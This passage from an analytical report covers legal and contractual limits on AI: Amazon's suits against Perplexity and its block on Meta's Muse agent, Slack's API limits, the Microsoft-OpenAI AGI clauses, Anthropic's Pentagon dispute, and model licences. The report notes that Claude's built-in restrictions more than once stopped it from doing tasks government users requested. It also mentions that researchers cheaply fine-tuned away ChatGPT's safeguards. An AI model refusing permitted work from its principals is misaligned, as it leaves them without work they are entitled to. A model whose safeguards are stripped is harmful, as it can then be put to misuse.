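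The Ninth Circuit had earlier held Power Ventures, a service that combined people's social media accounts, liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. But a lower court had declined to apply the law to BrandTotal, whose browser extension only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than BrandTotal's extension, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the absence of direct contact with Amazon's servers was decisive.

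The judges also worried that Amazon's broad definition of unauthorised access could make criminals of people who had only asked an agent to shop for them, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. American courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. Amazon argued partly that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which is more a risk to shoppers than to Amazon. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider.

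### How far the ruling reaches

The court limited its decision to the CFAA, the Californian law and the facts before it. An agent that contacted a website from its maker's servers, or that acted with less direction from the user, might be treated differently. The judges ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so they assessed who was likely to win and did not decide the case.

Amazon can still sue for breach of contract or interference with its computers, and the court noted in a footnote that its ruling does not affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn won on a contract claim against hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. That December hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and a judgment for $500,000.

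Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions, so under contract law the easiest people for it to sue are its own shoppers. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not responsible. He thinks it would be bad if people had to check every website's terms before using ordinary software, but he also asks why the law should ignore a site owner's clearly stated wishes. Amazon can close customers' accounts, but it would lose their purchases.

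Goldman compares the Perplexity ruling with Cablevision, where a court also decided that the customer, not the company storing the recordings, made the copies. Agent makers who design their products around the ruling could still lose in a higher court, as Aereo did after relying on Cablevision.

### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that can make purchases. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its shop, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, with a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking its conditions of use. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), both actions rely on contract law.

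Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which stay in secure storage. Amazon also argues that an app that places orders with another business should accept that business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

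Amazon wants to be able to refuse even a safe agent, so better security would not settle the dispute. It also has a commercial reason to refuse. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product is unlikely to need sponsored listings. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

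An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which helps explain why Perplexity refused to label Comet's traffic. But if no agents identified themselves, a shop could not tell a customer's assistant from a thief using a stolen password. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and barred shops from refusing them without good reason would address both problems, but neither Amazon nor Perplexity has an interest in accepting both parts.

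Muse is in a weaker position than Comet because it runs on Meta's cloud computers. Its requests probably come from Meta's machines instead of the shopper's, which makes them easier for Amazon to recognise. This design could also bring Meta closer to the direct access that the Ninth Circuit said might be unlawful. The court's ruling mattered to Comet's users, but Muse's users first faced Amazon's technical block.

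### Slack and the customer's own messages

Limits on AI in business software concern data that belongs to the customer. Many companies that use Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, also buy a separate AI tool that searches all their documents and messages at once. To work quickly, the tool usually copies the messages into its own index.

On 29 May 2025 Slack changed the terms of its programming interface to forbid bulk export of messages and their use for training language models. It also limited how fast commercial apps from outside its app shop could read messages. A newly installed app of this kind could make one request a minute and receive 15 messages each time. At that speed, reading a million messages would take 46 days. Under the earlier limit of 50 requests a minute for 1,000 messages each, it would have taken 20 minutes.

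Glean, which sells an AI search tool, told its customers that the change would make it harder to use their own data with the AI product they had chosen. Slack presented the change as a way to protect customer data. That concern is reasonable, since a full copy of a company's private conversations on another firm's computers could also leak. But Slack sells its own AI features, and the rule made competing products worse.

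Customers could adapt in several ways. Programs that a company wrote for its own use kept the old limits, so a business with enough programmers could build its own connection. Others could switch to Slack's AI or use Slack's live search interface, which returned results without letting an outside company keep a copy. Outside tools could therefore still work with Slack messages, but in a different way.

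Vendors of older business software face similar complaints. Celonis, whose software analyses how companies carry out their work, sued the German software maker SAP in an American court in March 2025, alleging that SAP was making it too difficult and expensive for customers to send their own records to outside tools. Customers rarely respond by replacing SAP's software, because doing so can take a large company years. A vendor can therefore impose limits that would drive many users away from a messaging app or shop.

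### Courts and competition authorities compared

| Decision | Starting point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Italy suspends WhatsApp's terms | Meta's change of terms | A little over 2 months |
| Brazil suspends WhatsApp's terms | Meta's change of terms | About 3 months |
| European Commission orders free access | Meta's change of terms | Nearly 8 months |
| Judge grants Amazon an injunction | Amazon's lawsuit | 4 months |
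| Ninth Circuit cancels it | The injunction | 5 months |
| hiQ accepts a judgment | Lawsuit over LinkedIn's data | Over 5 years |

The Commission's time includes the weeks it spent examining the fee Meta introduced on 4 March. It issued new objections six weeks later and made its order eight weeks after that. AT&T had similarly gained time by redrafting its ban on outside telephone equipment each time it lost.

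The WhatsApp order was only the Commission's second interim order under the current rules, which date from 2003. The first, in 2019, required the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts. That case ended about a year after proceedings opened, when Broadcom agreed to suspend such clauses for seven years.

The table compares different kinds of protection. The Commission told Meta to open its interface, so Meta could not lawfully substitute a technical block. The Ninth Circuit only refused to treat Perplexity's agent as a hacking tool. It did not require Amazon to let the agent in, so Amazon could still look for a better way to block it. An excluded company in the United States would have to bring its own competition case to win the kind of order that WhatsApp's rivals received.

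### Can a few months settle a market?

Ribera defended the order by saying that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". People often try one assistant and keep it because it works well enough and remembers their earlier conversations. More users bring a company more income and more information about what to improve. A small company that loses its main route to customers may also run out of money before its case is decided, as ROSS did during its lawsuit with Thomson Reuters.

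The growth of the market makes a large difference. If the number of users doubles every *d* months, the share of them who arrived during the last *t* months is:

share of users who arrived during the exclusion = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)

If the number of people using AI assistants doubles every six months and a platform excludes a rival assistant for eight months, 60% of all users at the end of that period will have chosen their first assistant while the rival was absent. In a market that grows by 5% a year, only about 3% will have done so. If half of these new users never try another assistant, the rival loses access to 30% of the fast-growing market but less than 2% of the slow-growing one.

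These are upper limits for a platform like WhatsApp, because many people choose an assistant elsewhere. The calculation also depends heavily on the share of users who stay with their first choice. That share may be much lower than half, because trying another chatbot takes a few minutes and is often free. Spotify still overtook the American services that had signed up subscribers while it waited for licences.

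But Spotify built a business in Europe while it waited. A company with most of its users on WhatsApp in one or two countries would have had no comparable market to grow in. The case for a quick order is therefore strongest for services such as Luzia and Zapia and weaker for OpenAI, which Meta chose to name in its complaint.

The Commission's order ends when the investigation does, or in June 2029 at the latest. The investigation has no deadline and could outlast the order, which would leave Meta free to charge rivals again before anyone has ruled on whether the original ban was legal.

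## Contracts between AI suppliers and their customers

Meta and Amazon used their terms to keep other companies' AI products off their platforms. AI companies also limit what customers may do with their models or what a business partner may build. A customer who objects can renegotiate or buy from another supplier.

### What Microsoft agreed not to build

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has since put in more than $13 billion. It received a licence to OpenAI's models, which it built into its own products and sold through Azure, its cloud-computing service. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that, in return, Microsoft agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to cap the computing power it used to train a model. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform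 humans at most economically valuable work". The ban on pursuing AGI was to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

The contract is private, and accounts of it differ. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Fortune that the computing cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

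The bar ended on 28 October 2025, when a new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies (OpenAI, 2025). A cap still applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI, but it was well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The bar ended four to five years early. Its start date is not public. It lasted a little over six of about eleven planned years if it began with the 2019 investment, or less than three of seven or eight if it began with a larger investment in 2023.

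OpenAI had a strong reason to give it up, because the company wanted to restructure its for-profit arm before a possible stock-market listing and Microsoft was withholding its approval. In the October agreement, Microsoft supported the restructuring and held a stake of about 27% afterwards, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a team to build "superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than people. In June 2026 it released seven models of its own, including a reasoning model trained from scratch. In the VentureBeat interview *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), Suleyman said these were "very early days". He wanted Microsoft to be able to build the best models in the world by 2030 and called that "a long transition".

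It is hard to estimate how long the bar delayed Microsoft, because the company also faced other obstacles. Its engineers had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's techniques, and Suleyman reportedly complained that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. If Microsoft would otherwise have begun its programme when Suleyman and several colleagues joined in March 2024, the bar delayed it by 19 months. The delay would be shorter if the new team had first needed time to recruit people and obtain chips, and longer if Microsoft would have hired such a team sooner without the bar.

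Microsoft's customers lost much less, because they could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft or buy from Anthropic and Google. The bar may have affected prices and choice by holding back a possible competitor, but it did not keep advanced AI off the market.

### A clause that depended on reaching AGI

From 2019, OpenAI's board could also cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if it decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder, this was meant to stop such a powerful technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

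Contracts usually end on a date, but this clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the arrival of AGI, which the two companies defined differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was near. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy.

The companies had added a second definition in 2023. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profit owed to investors. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, which gave it a way to dispute any announcement that would have ended its rights.

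*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through OpenAI's public statements. The October 2025 agreement removed most of the clause's force by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. Reaching AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but a panel of independent experts now had to verify that OpenAI had reached it. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

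Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison read as the end of the AGI clause. The companies had reopened talks because OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

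| Term | Intended to last until | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft may not pursue AGI alone | 2030 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI may cut off Microsoft's access on reaching AGI | No fixed date | October 2025, unused |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and sale of OpenAI's programming interface only through Azure | AGI | April 2026 |

None of these terms lasted as long as planned. Microsoft and OpenAI had come to compete for the same business customers, and each change gave one of them something it needed more than the old restriction. Under the Azure rule, businesses that used Amazon's cloud could still buy OpenAI's models from OpenAI or Microsoft, with some extra trouble.

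### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the American military did not end in a compromise. Federal contractors had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for military and intelligence customers, but it still prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to.

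In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the penalties Hegseth said he might impose: invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government, or declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would let the military exclude its products. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February.

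The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notices came in early March, and a 6 March order gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude.

#### The Pentagon's reasons

The department argued that it could not rely on a supplier that kept control over what its product would do. An official memorandum, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), noted that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and trained parameters, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, and Anthropic suggested there had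 been a misunderstanding.

The worry had some basis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A commander cannot easily plan around a tool that may refuse an order. The government also maintained that elected leaders and their officials, not a private company, should decide how to use lawful weapons.

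#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in the versions it delivered. Its limits on use were in the contract, and the Pentagon had worked under the same terms for over a year.

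The reliability argument could weaken as models improve, but the surveillance argument would not. Neither justifies giving a supplier the final say over a lawful use, although any supplier may decline to sell. The Pentagon's argument could justify choosing another company, but it is a weaker reason to bar its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

### Two laws, two results

Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

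| Law | First ruling in 2026 | Later ruling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, which covers military purchases | 26 March: a judge in San Francisco suspended the designation | 27 August: the same judge struck it down |
| Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing | 8 April: an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation | 25 September: the court upheld it, 2–1 |

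The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and that Anthropic had not received proper notice. The threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security only days before the department called the company a danger. MeriTalk reported that Lin also set aside decisions by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. She said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

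The 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk covers the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued before the appeals court in Washington that the law was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that to manipulate a product could simply mean to control it skilfully, whatever the motive. On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits the definition even if it does so openly and with good intentions.

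Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" from the surrounding words and concluded that the law covered deliberate subversion carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin relied on officials' public attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance". The majority in Washington found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that free-speech law does not protect such a refusal. The majority's explanation fits the order of events in February, but it does not explain why Trump's ban also covered agencies that had no military contract with Anthropic.

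The Washington ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force, and Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that appeals could take years. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers had said contractors could still use Claude for non-military work. But after the September decision, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether.

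### What the refusal prevented

Anthropic did not permit the Pentagon to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department did not use the Defense Production Act to force the company to allow these uses.

It did not prevent the military from using AI for those purposes, because the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that the move to them was about two-thirds complete, and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks with little disruption. The department and its contractors had until 29 September, a little over seven months after the refusal, to remove Anthropic's software.

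If the new suppliers accepted "any lawful use", the delay was therefore at most about seven months. It may have been much shorter for any particular use, because the Pentagon already had other suppliers. If the new contracts contain their own limits, the restriction could last longer. The switch does not prove that the military has used any model for either purpose, and the demand covered only lawful uses.

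Anthropic's refusal would have blocked the two uses only if every other capable supplier had also refused. The Pentagon needed only one willing AI company, whereas Spotify needed all four major labels to agree, so having more AI suppliers shortens the wait.

Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A record label that refused Spotify lost only the income from Spotify, but Anthropic's customer could punish it through purchasing law. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, the technology trade group that helped pay for the Cablevision research, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn the 2018 law into a way of coercing suppliers. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrower reading of the law. Judge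 Henderson raised the same concern. Other AI companies now have a reason to avoid limits like Anthropic's in military contracts.

### Rules for ordinary customers

Few customers negotiate an acceptable-use policy as the Pentagon did. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found that all 86 generative AI tools they examined came with terms, and that the overwhelming majority let the supplier, but not the user, change them at any time. These suppliers can therefore forbid a use after a customer has built a product around it, or quietly permit something they used to forbid.

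Besides closing accounts, a supplier can train its model to refuse certain requests and watch for misuse, but these methods leave gaps. By late 2024, companies' terms prohibited tailored professional advice, but their models still answered medical, legal and financial questions, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Researchers had also removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar, using OpenAI's customisation service. Closer monitoring would catch more misuse, but suppliers would have to read customers' confidential requests.

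### Licences for models that anyone can download

Makers of open-weight models cannot close a user's account, so many of them attach licences that forbid harmful uses. The licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibit harassment and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

Peter Henderson, a Princeton computer scientist, and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who also worked on the patent-demand survey, doubt that courts would enforce such licences. Their argument in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* has several steps:

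1. A licence gives permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, and an open-weight licence relies on copyright for that power.
2. Copyright protects human expression. A model's parameters are numbers that an automated process produces, so copyright probably does not cover them.
3. Without copyright, the maker has only contract law, which does not reach someone who got a copy from another user and never accepted the terms.
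4. Even against someone who did accept, some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright leaves free.

The fourth step is the least certain because American courts disagree about it, as the ProCD and X rulings showed. A model maker that sued a direct customer in a favourable court might win.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, AI suppliers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts. People were using open image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which the licences forbade, but no model maker had sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites offering such pictures, but under a state law on unfair business practices. This supports Henderson and Lemley's conclusion that legislators should ban harmful uses directly and not depend on companies' licences.

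California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires makers of AI systems to put hidden marks in generated content and to require licensees, by contract, to preserve them. A maker that learns that a licensee has disabled the marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it applies whether or not copyright protects the model.

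### Bans on training a rival

Suppliers also use their terms to restrict competitors. OpenAI prohibits using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have similar rules. The suppliers are concerned about distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Meta's downloadable Llama model on answers from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, a small model whose output resembled the OpenAI model's.

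Bans on using a model's output to compete with its supplier are even harder to defend in court than limits on harmful uses. Several suppliers impose such a ban while giving customers ownership of the output. A developer can also train on answers that other people have posted online, without accepting the supplier's terms. Judges might refuse to enforce a ban because it restricts competition. Henderson and Lemley call these terms "noxious as a matter of public policy", though a supplier could reply that rivals would otherwise copy expensive work cheaply.

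Meta dropped its own ban after about a year. The licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, prohibited using the model to improve other large language models, but the licence for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, allowed it if the new model's name began with "Llama". Some companies still follow the bans, or say they do. Microsoft emphasised in June 2026 that it had trained its new reasoning model without distilling anyone else's models.

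A supplier can cut off a customer's access without going to court, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in August 2025. This stops future questions but cannot recover answers that a competitor has already collected.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

If every closed supplier turns a customer away, the customer can run an open-weight model instead. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest closed models. That April, Willison described one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, as "almost on the frontier" at a fraction of the price.

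The delay caused by a supplier's ban depends on which models can do the job. If an open-weight model already can, the ban delays the use only by the time needed to set that model up. If only the newest closed models can, the delay might last a few months, until an open-weight model catches up. The use would be blocked permanently only if open-weight models never caught up or a law banned it for everyone.

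The lag is not the only factor, because running a large model also requires expensive computers and skilled staff. Chinese models are an unlikely choice for the Pentagon, which had American suppliers available. A small company would probably find it easier to switch to another closed supplier, as the Pentagon did.

### What a 12-month delay means when models improve quickly

A DAT recorder sold in 1990 did much the same as one from 1987, so buyers who waited those three years went without the machine but missed little improvement in it. AI models change much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the longest task a model completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling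 about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.

If task length doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *t* months it grows by this factor:

growth in task length = 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. A customer limited to last year's model would therefore have one that handles tasks about a tenth as long as the current model can. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the year-old model would manage about 2.7 hours.

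| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 48 months | 13.3 | 10,000 times |

The last row shows why the calculation should not be extended very far. Multiplying 27 hours by 10,000 gives a task that would take one person more than a century of full-time work. METR has measured nothing close to that long, and there is no evidence that the trend will continue for four years.

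Even the figure for a 12-month delay depends on the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, which makes a year's delay an eightfold difference in time horizon. A six-month doubling time would make it fourfold.

The measure also covers only part of what customers want from AI. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and slower on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. A company that wants help with such work would lose much less than a factor of ten by waiting a year. Tasks ten times as long are also not necessarily worth ten times as much.

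AI models may perform worse inside companies than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with task lengths projected from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. But Naam's projections start from different benchmarks, so they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

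The largest limitation of the tenfold figure is its assumption that a private restriction keeps the customer on an old model for the whole year, which few contracts do. The Pentagon lost access to Claude and moved to other current models, so its loss was the difference between those models and Claude. A customer that does have to wait catches up as soon as the restriction ends, because it can start with the newest model, but it cannot recover the work it would have done in the meantime.
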